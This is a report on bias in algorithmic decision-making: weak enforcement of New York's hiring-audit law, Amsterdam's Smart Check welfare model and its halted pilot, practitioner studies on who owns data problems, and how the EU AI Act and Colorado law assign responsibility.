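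The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right department. The low number of complaints is unsurprising because rejected applicants seldom know whether software assessed them. Employment regulators also do not routinely inspect employers as bank examiners inspect lenders.

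Mills reports that fines can reach $1,500 a day per violation. Employers are fined for skipping the audit or the notices, but Local Law 144 does not require them to act on the audit's result. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a published ratio that low would help an applicant sue, which gives the employer some reason to act. But the employer can only ask the vendor for a better model or stop using the tool. The vendor could correct the model for every customer, but this law does not require it to.

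## Welfare checks in Amsterdam: a city that tried to correct its own model

Amsterdam built its own model, Smart Check, to select which welfare applications its investigators should examine, so it could correct the model without asking a vendor. The city trained it on its own records, found it biased, corrected it, and tried it on real applicants before ending the project.

In 2023 the city also gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Independent evaluations of public systems in use are still scarce, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency.

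Dutch officials had recent reasons for caution. For years the tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. It ordered some families to repay six-figure sums (OpenGlobalRights, *Hollow rights victories?*). Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reproduces MIT Technology Review's story, reports that nearly 35,000 parents were accused over six years, most of them migrants or migrants' children. An algorithm had helped to select them, and a student thesis by van der Graaf reports that it treated non-Dutch nationality and low income as risk factors. Officials who check one group more often will find more errors there, which can seem to confirm that the group is riskier. The government resigned over the scandal in early 2021. A year earlier, a court had ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare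 fraud, because the law behind it did not strike a fair balance with privacy (*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025)).

### What Smart Check predicted

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and refers it to an investigator if it looks suspicious. The investigator can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the applicant may have to wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, who advises the city on welfare policy. The city's model, Smart Check, would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

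Developers began work on the model in 2019. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the application had proved "investigation-worthy". They chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns how much each feature adds to the score and sums these amounts, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. The 15 features included assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. An older Amsterdam scorecard had counted gender, neighborhood and parenthood as risk factors.

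City employees had produced the labels, and the city conceded that their judgments were partly subjective, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The labels were also selective, because the city had investigated only some people. Over half the training cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

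### What welfare recipients objected to

In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after further meetings, the council advised the city to stop, arguing that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory and that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

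Some arithmetic supports the objection about proportion. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 30 of the applications are fraudulent. A model that catches 24 of the 30 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 970 will flag 97 honest people, about four-fifths of everyone it flags. The city could reply that its caseworkers also investigated many people needlessly, and that it was looking for honest mistakes as well as fraud.

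The developers dropped age and reduced the number of variables, but they carried on with the project. On openresearch.amsterdam, the city calls citizen participation "crucial" to development. It was crucial to the choice of variables, but the people the model would screen had no vote on whether to build it, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed. Elected city councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the city had scheduled the pilot for.

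### Four measures and one correction

The city tested the first version on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of the first version's fairness, which gave conflicting results.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
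| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure, but it appears to have been harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The measures disagree partly because the base rates differed. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications in these data were investigation-worthy, compared with 60% of the non-Dutch ones.

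The city chose to equalize the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the last measure as too focused on the model's efficiency. But equalizing the second measure does not give innocent people in each group an equal chance of being flagged. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, it would have flagged 26% of the innocent Dutch applicants and 34% of the innocent non-Dutch ones, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were innocent.

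The first version of the model left out nationality and gender, but it was biased even by the city's measure. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

The developers corrected the model by reweighing, which gives some training records more influence than others. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to records of people with a Western nationality and less to the rest, and they did the opposite among cases with nothing to investigate. On the earlier applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

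The developers did not try to correct other gaps. Men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighing increased an innocent full-time parent's chance of being flagged relative to an innocent non-parent's. The gap in the last measure in the table also widened. Yet before the pilot, the city said in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing method on "almost all sensitive characteristics".

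### The pilot on live applications

The pilot ended in August 2023. It had begun in April according to the city, or in June according to Lighthouse. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved attention. The bias had also changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse found that it also put applicants with children at a disadvantage, which the city had never checked for.

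The excess of flags is the easier failure to explain. A model trained on files of which about half are investigation-worthy will give scores that are too high when few new applications are. If only that proportion has changed, the correct odds for an applicant are

odds from the score × odds in the new population / odds in the training data.

Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. If we use the caseworkers' flagging rate as a rough guide and assume that 7% of new applications are worth investigating, the odds at that cut-off are (0.56/0.44) × (0.07/0.93) = 0.096, so an application that scored 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. Lighthouse notes that the city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

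A higher cut-off would not necessarily have removed the bias, because reweighing fits the correction to the people in the old files. Suppose that having several addresses was common among non-Dutch people in those files, and that reweighing made addresses count for less and assets for more. If many of the new Dutch applicants had savings but valid applications, the corrected model would wrongly flag them. It could not adjust, because nationality is not one of its inputs and its weights are fixed. Nobody has established that this happened in Amsterdam, and Lighthouse could not determine why the model deteriorated.

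Chance may also have played a part. If half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 61 women and 50 men, it would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often. A model that treated the sexes alike would still produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, more than a quarter of the time. Smaller groups are even harder to test. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model corrected for migrants as a whole could still discriminate against migrant women. A group that makes up 5% of 1,600 applicants has 80 members, and if the model wrongly flagged 7% of them, the city would have only five or six cases to judge by.

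In its final evaluation, the city called the bias analysis inconclusive, which fits these numbers better than a firm finding that the model discriminated against women and Dutch people. For the same reason, the city should have been less confident about its earlier success.

### The model against the caseworkers

Unusually, the city had run the same bias test on its caseworkers as on its model. The table shows which group each was more likely to wrongly flag, by the city's chosen measure.

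| Who or what did the screening | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version, earlier applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected version, earlier applications | About equal | Men |
| Corrected version, pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, the model's errors were skewed in the same direction as the caseworkers', but nobody can say which was fairer to those applicants. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, while according to the Pulitzer Center story, a human also reviewed each application. The register describes an employee checking each flagged application before a full investigation. This check gives applicants some protection, but it is not an independent comparison, because the employee already knows that the model flagged the file.

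The accounts also conflict over performance. The city reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and that false positives fell. Lighthouse found that the model led to more investigations with almost the same success rate, which would mean more false positives. For example, if half of the people flagged are innocent, caseworkers who flag 100 people wrongly flag 50, and a model that flags 140 wrongly flags 70. Both accounts can be right only if they count false positives differently. Lighthouse's account is more detailed, but it also relies on totals from the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

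A deeper problem affects every row of the table, because a flag counts as wrong only if a city employee later decides there was nothing to investigate. If employees found fault more readily with migrants' paperwork, some unjustified flags against migrants would count as correct. The finding that caseworkers were harder on Dutch applicants could therefore be accurate, or it could reflect the prejudice the city was trying to measure.

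### Stopping, and two views of it

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot, and the council backed him the following April. The city could not rule out that the model discriminated. De Koning and others had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, and Deloitte, a consulting firm, received another €35,000. The total is uncertain because the city's own staff did much of the work.

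The safeguard that worked in Amsterdam was the trial on real applicants, some of whom may have faced needless investigations because of it. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved the project beforehand. Still, Amsterdam tested its model for bias, published the results and stopped after fewer than 1,600 live applications. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its own for bias.

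Others think the city should never have tried. De Zwart told the city in early November 2023 that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Amnesty International opposes such uses of AI in social services altogether. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, is less sure. She thinks such uses should be possible in some cases "if you really do it right", according to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, but doubts that doing it right is worth the expense. She also points out that fairness methods can measure a difference between groups but can't determine whether it is justified.

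Ending the pilot did not remove the bias from welfare screening, because the work went back to caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, described stopping as "a bit like no decision". No finite test can make it certain that a model does not discriminate, and the city did not require that certainty of its employees. The better reason for stopping is that the pilot showed no clear benefit to justify the risk. If the projected savings had appeared, they would have covered the estimated cost in about three months.

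That result does not make the attempt unreasonable, but the city could have learned much of it more safely. Caseworkers could have kept deciding which applications to investigate while the model scored the same applications, with its scores hidden from them. Investigators could then have examined a random sample of the files that neither had flagged. This would have taken longer and still meant checking some innocent people, but no one would have been investigated because an unproven model had flagged them, and the city could have compared the model directly with its caseworkers.

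### What the city did next

Bodaar said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. It did plan to study its existing process. In a 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the alderman proposed a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias plays a part. Random checks would provide outcomes for people nobody had suspected, which the training data lacked. The alderman also promised lower fines and a sharper distinction between deliberate abuse and honest mistakes, which would reduce the harm from a wrongful or trivial finding however applicants were screened. By mid-2025, however, the city had postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process several times.

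De Zwart had asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Since July 2025, Amsterdam has used a tool that comes a little closer to that. It picks out qualifying requests for municipal tax relief, so it still helps only people who apply, and an employee makes the final decision (Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*).

Perhaps few Dutch authorities could repeat even the checks that Amsterdam made. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that officials often do not know the government's framework for using algorithms or find it too complex, that entries in the national register are incomplete, and that purchased algorithms are a blind spot. Amsterdam was able to retrain Smart Check and open it to journalists because it had built the model itself.

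## Why data problems lack an owner: studies of practitioners

In Amsterdam, one organization controlled the records, the model and the decision. In most of the other cases, control was split among several organizations, and each could say that another was responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, each can often say truthfully that someone else played the decisive part. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in a 1980 article about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996.

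Suppose an applicant from group B deserves a credit score of 655, and the lender's cut-off is 640. An error in the credit bureau's file takes off 10 points. The vendor's choice of variables takes off another 10, so the applicant scores 635 and the lender refuses the loan. The bureau and the vendor can each truthfully say that its error alone would have left the applicant at 645, above the cut-off. The lender can say it applied one cut-off to everybody. Yet either the bureau or the vendor could have prevented the refusal by correcting its own error.

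*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies her earlier argument to machine learning. She held that people are to blame for harm they cause through a faulty action, and that the cause is hard to find when many hands are involved. In machine learning, one group chooses the data and the label, another picks a type of model, others train many versions and keep the best, and someone else monitors the result. Many teams also start from a model that another company trained for general use. Developers can also excuse a biased result as one of the errors that every model makes. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem. If they are right, the difficulty lies mostly in how organizations divide the work, and researchers can study that by asking the people who do it.

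### Data that somebody else collected

Data problems often begin because people collected the records for another purpose. The hospital algorithm used insurance claims, which existed to pay for treatment, so billing staff had no reason to ask whether cost measured illness equally well for everyone.

Wang and Groth (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, heard about similar gaps from 14 practitioners in the EU, whose data must satisfy European privacy and AI rules. Between April and December 2025 they interviewed ten people who work with data or models, mostly at large companies, and four legal and compliance specialists at audit firms. A data scientist who builds models to predict disease said the teams supplying the data did not always know what mattered for the model. Such teams cannot easily tell a harmless gap in the records from a serious one.

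Knowledge about the data then gets lost as the data move. One manager said that by the time a dataset arrived, nobody really knew who had checked what. A data scientist at a bank joked that reconstructing a dataset's history would mean chasing five teams and seven tools, and described spending weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report. Other teams kept notes in several places and discovered during audits that the notes were inconsistent. An analyst's team thought the legal department was reviewing its procedures, while the legal department thought the team was in control of them. Both sides were apparently sincere, which makes this close to a pure case of the problem of many hands.

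Wang and Groth recruited participants through professional contacts and industry events and did not see the companies' internal systems, so their interviews cannot establish how common these gaps are. But people describing their own employers have more reason to play down such problems than to invent them.

*Advancing Data Equity* (Cunningham, Shao and colleagues, 2025) studied workers closer to the raw data, those who prepare text and speech for language models. It surveyed 47 of them in the United States in late 2023 and held a focus group with five the following March. Thirty-six of those surveyed had collected or labeled training data, but only 11 (23.4%) had experience mitigating bias in it. Most seemed to care, since 76.6% rated it important or very important for data teams to build systems that represent users' experiences accurately. One respondent had not involved people from different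 communities because the data had usually been collected already. In the focus group, a language engineer mentioned the cost of corrections, the damage to an employer's reputation if someone finds a bias, and short contracts that give workers little reason to take on a hard problem.

Even if the sample of 47 had been random, the true share behind the 23.4% figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 14% and 37%. But the researchers recruited partly through networks of people interested in AI fairness, who have probably worked on bias more often than their colleagues. A low share could also reflect an ordinary division of labor, in which someone who transcribes speech leaves bias to a specialist. The figure doesn't distinguish teams that have such a specialist from teams that don't.

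### People who see the problem but cannot decide

In 2021, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues described the low status of data work after interviewing 53 practitioners in India, Africa and the United States. Their paper's title, "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work," quotes one of them. Employers rewarded better models but seldom careful records. Neglected errors in the data caused trouble much later, and 92% of the people interviewed had experienced at least one such chain of problems.

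Working conditions have partly improved since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. In the older studies, developers often tested for bias only after a public incident or because one employee pushed for it. Studies since 2023 more often describe regular tests and specialist jobs. One researcher went back in 2023 to 26 people first interviewed in 2020, and they said their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But more than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, found that companies gave this work too little support compared with building and releasing products.

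That count measures how often researchers heard the complaint, not what share of companies have the problem. Interviews were the most common method, and the participants came mainly from Western countries. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, so they have little obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's failings.

The interviews suggest how the lack of support affects a particular decision. An engineer at a bank, asked about a model that performed badly for some groups, told Wang and Groth, "We want to fix it, but the business still wants the model live." Malone-Gawu (2025) reports similar comments in *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation based on interviews with AI professionals. One participant said that people could point out a bias but "must still deliver the product," and another called developers "only one piece of the puzzle." The dissertation gives the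 number of participants as nine, lists ten and elsewhere mentions eleven, so it is better used as an illustration than as separate confirmation.

These accounts do not fit the problem of many hands very well. The engineer at the bank knew what was wrong and who wanted the model released anyway. The people on the business side had the authority to delay it but not enough reason to. Describing this as a problem without an owner understates their responsibility. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework for cases in which nobody answers for an AI system, likewise distinguishes responsibility diluted across teams from responsibility that people push onto others.

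When a company assigns nobody to the work, it often falls to an employee who cares about it. Wang and Groth's participants described overloaded "compliance champions" who spent much of their time turning legal rules into engineering tasks. Earlier research found that such people were short of resources and formal authority. As with the fair-lending teams at US banks, the business can ignore their advice, but they usually lack the support those teams get from a regulator who inspects the files.

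Champions may also lack the training they need. In a 2022 study covered by the review, some practitioners tried to remove bias by dropping sex from the data, which is the same step that made the invented lender's decisions worse. An employee who understood the problem this way could do damage if given full authority.

### Missing information about groups

Some teams cannot find a bias because they do not know which groups people belong to. Deng and colleagues report that restrictions on demographic data hinder testing, particularly in finance, and make it harder to recruit people from marginalized groups to try out a system. Often a different company holds the data. For example, a firm may want to test a model it supplies, but its customer has the sensitive information about users.

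Wang and Groth found that infrastructure teams inside companies usually control access to data, and that their rules leave some datasets too open and others hard to reach. A developer might therefore have permission to train a model on people's records but not to see the column needed to test it for bias.

Collecting data on race, religion or disability everywhere would be a poor solution, because people have good reasons not to share it with every company they deal with. But a company without this data will not produce evidence of a disparity that someone could use against it, so privacy may be a real obstacle for some companies and an excuse for others.

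### Companies that each see one part

The division of labor is hardest to overcome when the work is split between companies. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. One engineer, who built machine translation demonstrations from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the underlying software framework because others had made it. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and he placed "the final responsibility" with the client who deployed the service. Widder and Nafus took this as a description of how his industry organizes its work rather than as an excuse.

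Engineers divide large programs into modules so that each person can use a part without knowing how it works inside. This lets thousands of people build one system, but in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus explain that modularity also splits up the knowledge needed to ask ethical questions. A programmer can check that a translation module returns a sentence in the right format without learning whose writing its developers trained it on or where a client will use it.

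Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, seem to make the opposite complaint, that AI supply chains lack the modularity that would make failures easy to isolate and correct. Both complaints can be right, because companies can divide the work more easily than they can separate its effects. A lender cannot remove one biased source from a model that a vendor has already trained on it, and if that model's outputs become training data for another system, no one can tell from the outputs alone where they came from.

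Each company therefore has a limited view of decisions made earlier in the chain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call this limit an "accountability horizon," a term Deng and colleagues adopt. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. It adds that some risks appear only when parts are combined. In the credit-score example, the bureau and the vendor could each have tested their own part and found that a 10-point error did not change this applicant's result.

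The engineers' accounts make the problem believable, but nobody yet knows what share of biased decisions involves a supplier that the deployer could not see. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that few studies have documented which organizations depend on which others.

### Documentation, stewards and audits

The simplest proposal is to document each dataset. A standard form, often called a datasheet, records who collected the data and why, which people the data cover, and what is known to be missing. It addresses two problems: teams lose knowledge when data pass between them, and data get reused for new purposes. If the insurance claims had come with a note against using cost as a measure of illness, the developer would at least have had a warning.

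Companies increasingly use documentation forms, according to Deng and colleagues, and some now count good documentation toward employees' performance targets. Older studies found that missing documentation made results harder to explain and frustrated teams who took over a project. These findings are decent evidence that documentation helps people work together, but not that it makes decisions fairer. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments.

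The main objection is that people write the documents too late. Wang and Groth's participants usually wrote them after the fact, and the documents soon went out of date as the models changed. AI assistants could summarize the code but could not keep the documents current. A datasheet also doesn't require anyone to act, so a team can record that its data under-represent older people and release the model anyway.

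Another proposal is to appoint a data steward, a named employee who is responsible for a dataset from collection to deletion. This would settle disputes like the one between the analyst's team and its legal department, and it could give an informal champion a recognized job. Wang and Groth's participants asked for explicit roles, and Deng and colleagues recommend defined responsibilities, dedicated staff and a route for raising concerns. Both studies show demand for stewards, but neither compares companies with and without them, so the evidence that stewards reduce bias is weaker than the evidence for any of the other arrangements.

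To be useful, a steward needs the power to delay a release, which the business side is reluctant to give up. Without that power, the steward would just be an easier person to blame. Even with it, the steward has no authority outside the company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes this point about whole systems, arguing that recording a company as the owner does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. A hospital's steward can refuse to install a vendor's model but cannot change its label. The hospital would need a contract that entitles it to information and corrections, and a small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get one.

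Internal audits counter the rewards for speed and performance by requiring someone other than the developers to test a model before release. The fair-lending teams are the best evidence that companies can sustain such testing for decades, though they did so largely because of examiners. Elsewhere, recent studies describe dedicated procedures for testing fairness, and some companies now run these tests routinely. But in studies published as recently as 2024 and 2025, practitioners said that deadlines left them time for only superficial checks. Some researchers have proposed review boards modeled on the committees that approve research on people. Deng and colleagues found that such boards are rare and often lack clear authority or resources.

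A more serious worry about internal audits is that companies will adopt them without changing their decisions. Deng and colleagues draw a parallel with Edelman's research on the personnel departments that US employers built up in response to anti-discrimination law. Courts came to treat the departments' procedures as evidence of diligence, even where employers' practices stayed the same. A bias audit could serve a company in the same way. One useful test is whether an audit has ever delayed or stopped a release. A company could report this without revealing anything about the model.

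An outside auditor with enough access can deal with several causes at once. The auditor can follow a problem from one company to another, combine a model's scores with group data the developer lacks, and reach a conclusion the business side dislikes. There is good evidence that audits with such access find bias, as the study of the hospital algorithm did, but auditors under New York City's hiring law struggled to get data. The evidence that audits lead to correction is weaker, since nobody outside the manufacturer seems to know how many hospitals received the version with the better label.

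The usual objection to outside audits is that they lack independence. When a company pays for an audit, it chooses what the auditor examines and on what terms, and Deng and colleagues do not consider the result truly independent. Giving auditors access also puts personal records and trade secrets at risk. Amsterdam reduced the risk to personal records by running the journalists' tests itself, but the journalists then had to trust the city's totals. Even a good outside auditor has no power to retrain the model.

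### Whether responsibility should follow power, cause or profit

All four arrangements help only if someone has a duty to act on what they reveal. One answer is to give that duty to whoever can fix the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes something close to this. It divides responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but keeps the organization that uses the system primarily responsible. This approach is practical because the bureau and the vendor in the example don't have to settle whose 10 points were decisive, since each could have removed its own error.

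How this principle applies also depends on how a developer releases a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) advises policymakers to consider this when they divide responsibilities. A deployer with enough expertise can retrain a model that anyone can download. But if customers can only send questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer keeps most of the power to correct it.

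But if a company is responsible only for what it has the power to do, it has a reason to give up power. It could buy a closed model instead of an open one, decline to collect information about groups, or sign a contract that forbids changes, and then claim that it can do nothing. The best reply is to hold the company responsible for what it had the power to do when it made those choices. Hopkins and colleagues stress that people design AI supply chains and could design them differently. If a hospital could have bought a model it was able to test but chose one it couldn't test, it should still be held responsible.

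Others would hold whoever caused the bias responsible for correcting it. It seems unfair to make a careful vendor fix a careless bureau's errors, and the bureau has little reason to avoid errors if it never bears the consequences. Nissenbaum relied on this ordinary idea of blame, which works well when one party made an identifiable mistake but badly for historical bias, because the causes are usually too scattered to blame one party.

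A company that earns money from a model's decisions could also be held responsible for compensating the people those decisions harm, whether or not it was at fault. Cooper and colleagues note that accountable parties may include some chosen because they have the money to pay, and that the law often considers who benefited. Under this approach, applicants could bring a claim without first tracing the whole supply chain. However, the party that profits most may have no access to the training data, and a city that screens welfare applications makes no profit.

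Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate who should correct a harm from who should pay for it. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to a harm: stopping it (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating for it (reparation) and preventing it. Stopping, correcting and preventing a harm all require some control over the system, so those duties have to fall to whoever has that control. Compensation requires only money, so whoever caused the harm or profited from it can be made to pay for that, and for repairs too.

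Suppose correcting a label would cost a vendor $300,000. The vendor has earned $1 million from the model, and 20 hospitals have saved $100,000 each, $2 million in total, by using it. If they share the cost in proportion to what they gained, the vendor pays $100,000 and each hospital pays $10,000, while the vendor does all the retraining. If the vendor had ignored warnings about the label, its part in causing the problem would be a good reason to charge it more. The parties could argue about these shares for years, so the vendor's duty to start retraining should not depend on the outcome.

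## Two attempts to assign the duty by law: the EU and Colorado

Lawmakers in the European Union and Colorado have tried to decide in advance who must deal with inherited bias. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives most of the work to the provider, its term for the developer. Colorado also passed a law in 2024, requiring both developers and deployers to guard against discrimination. In May 2026, before anyone had to comply, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires them to disclose information. As of early December 2026, neither the provider's duty under the EU act nor Colorado's new law had begun to apply.

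### What the EU requires of providers

The AI Act reserves its main duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including many of those used in hiring and public benefits. Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or produce a credit score are also high-risk, unless their purpose is to detect fraud. According to one of the act's recitals, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, credit scoring "may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination".

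The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, explains that a credit score is high-risk even if a credit agency produces it and a different company decides on the loan. The act therefore covers sellers of credit scores, unlike the US fair-lending statutes. The examples also include software that flags benefit applications for investigation, as Amsterdam's Smart Check did. But according to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, systems used only for pricing are not high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. A model that only sets interest rates might therefore fall outside the act, although the audited US lender apparently overcharged women through its pricing.

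Article 10 of the act governs how the provider of a high-risk system manages its training and testing data. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text, which lists eight matters the provider must address. Several closely match problems in the earlier cases.

| What the provider must address | Where it would have mattered |
|---|---|
| Where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone first collected them | Insurance claims, which existed to pay for treatment |
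| Assumptions about what the data measure | Hospital cost as a stand-in for illness |
| Biases likely to harm people's rights or cause illegal discrimination, especially where outputs influence later inputs | A lender whose refusals prevent new repayment records |
| Gaps in the data that prevent compliance | Repayment unknown for refused applicants |

The provider must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases it identifies. Its data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These quality standards do little against historical bias, because a complete and accurate record of prejudiced decisions could meet them. The duty to examine the data for bias is more useful, since it depends on how the data could affect people.

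Article 10 does not specify which measure of fairness a provider should use or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. A provider could test only for equal error rates and report that it had found no bias, even though a model that perfectly copied the old loan officers' decisions would pass that test. A regulator might not accept that report, but the technical standards that could give providers more detail are late.

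### What the EU requires of deployers

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must make sure that the data it feeds into the finished system are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls them. If a vendor's model expects a monthly salary and a lender enters zero for every self-employed applicant, the lender would have to correct those entries because it controls them. It would not have to examine the old loan decisions from which the model learned.

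The deployer must also monitor the system and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the vendor and the supervising authority and stop using the system. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules they already have under financial law. Such rules may work well at a bank with something like the fair-lending teams in the United States, but Article 26 does not require such a team.

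### When a deployer becomes the provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties as well if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that turns a general-purpose language model into a tool for judging loan applications would have changed the model's purpose in this way. It would then have to comply with Article 10, although it has probably never seen the model's training text.

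The original provider must help the new one by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. The 2026 amendments spelled out this help and let authorities fine companies that refuse it. But the original provider owes none of it if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A laboratory could put that statement in its terms and leave the bank with a duty it cannot carry out. The bank should then choose another model.

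The rule on substantial modification may discourage deployers from correcting bias themselves. A lender that retrains a vendor's model to narrow a gap might become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on such modifications in June. Until companies know which changes count as substantial, a cautious lender has a reason to report the problem and leave the model alone. There is still a good argument for the rule, because a correction can also do harm. When Amsterdam reweighted its records, its model became more likely to flag innocent full-time parents, relative to other innocent people.

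### The delay

The EU postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit, hiring and benefits, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Systems that are part of regulated products have until August 2, 2028. The amending regulation appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24 and entered into force three days later, six days before the original deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national arrangements for oversight were behind schedule, which had made compliance harder than expected.

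If a company puts a system on the market before the new date, the act's high-risk duties will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore keep using a biased model from 2027 until someone significantly redesigns it. That may not be very long, because credit models lose accuracy and lenders rebuild them.

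### Using sensitive data to find bias

Measuring a gap between groups requires knowing who belongs to which. If the invented lender's file did not record applicants' groups, it would show only that the officers approved 450 of 1,000 applicants, which could mean 45% of each group or 60% of one and 30% of the other. In the EU, recording this information is often legally difficult because data protection law generally forbids the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. These categories do not include sex or age.

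The 2026 regulation deals with this in a new Article 4a. The original act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data against bias. Article 4a extends the permission to their deployers, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. It covers only what is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and it has six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
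- The company limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people who have a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The company records why it needed these data and why others would not do.

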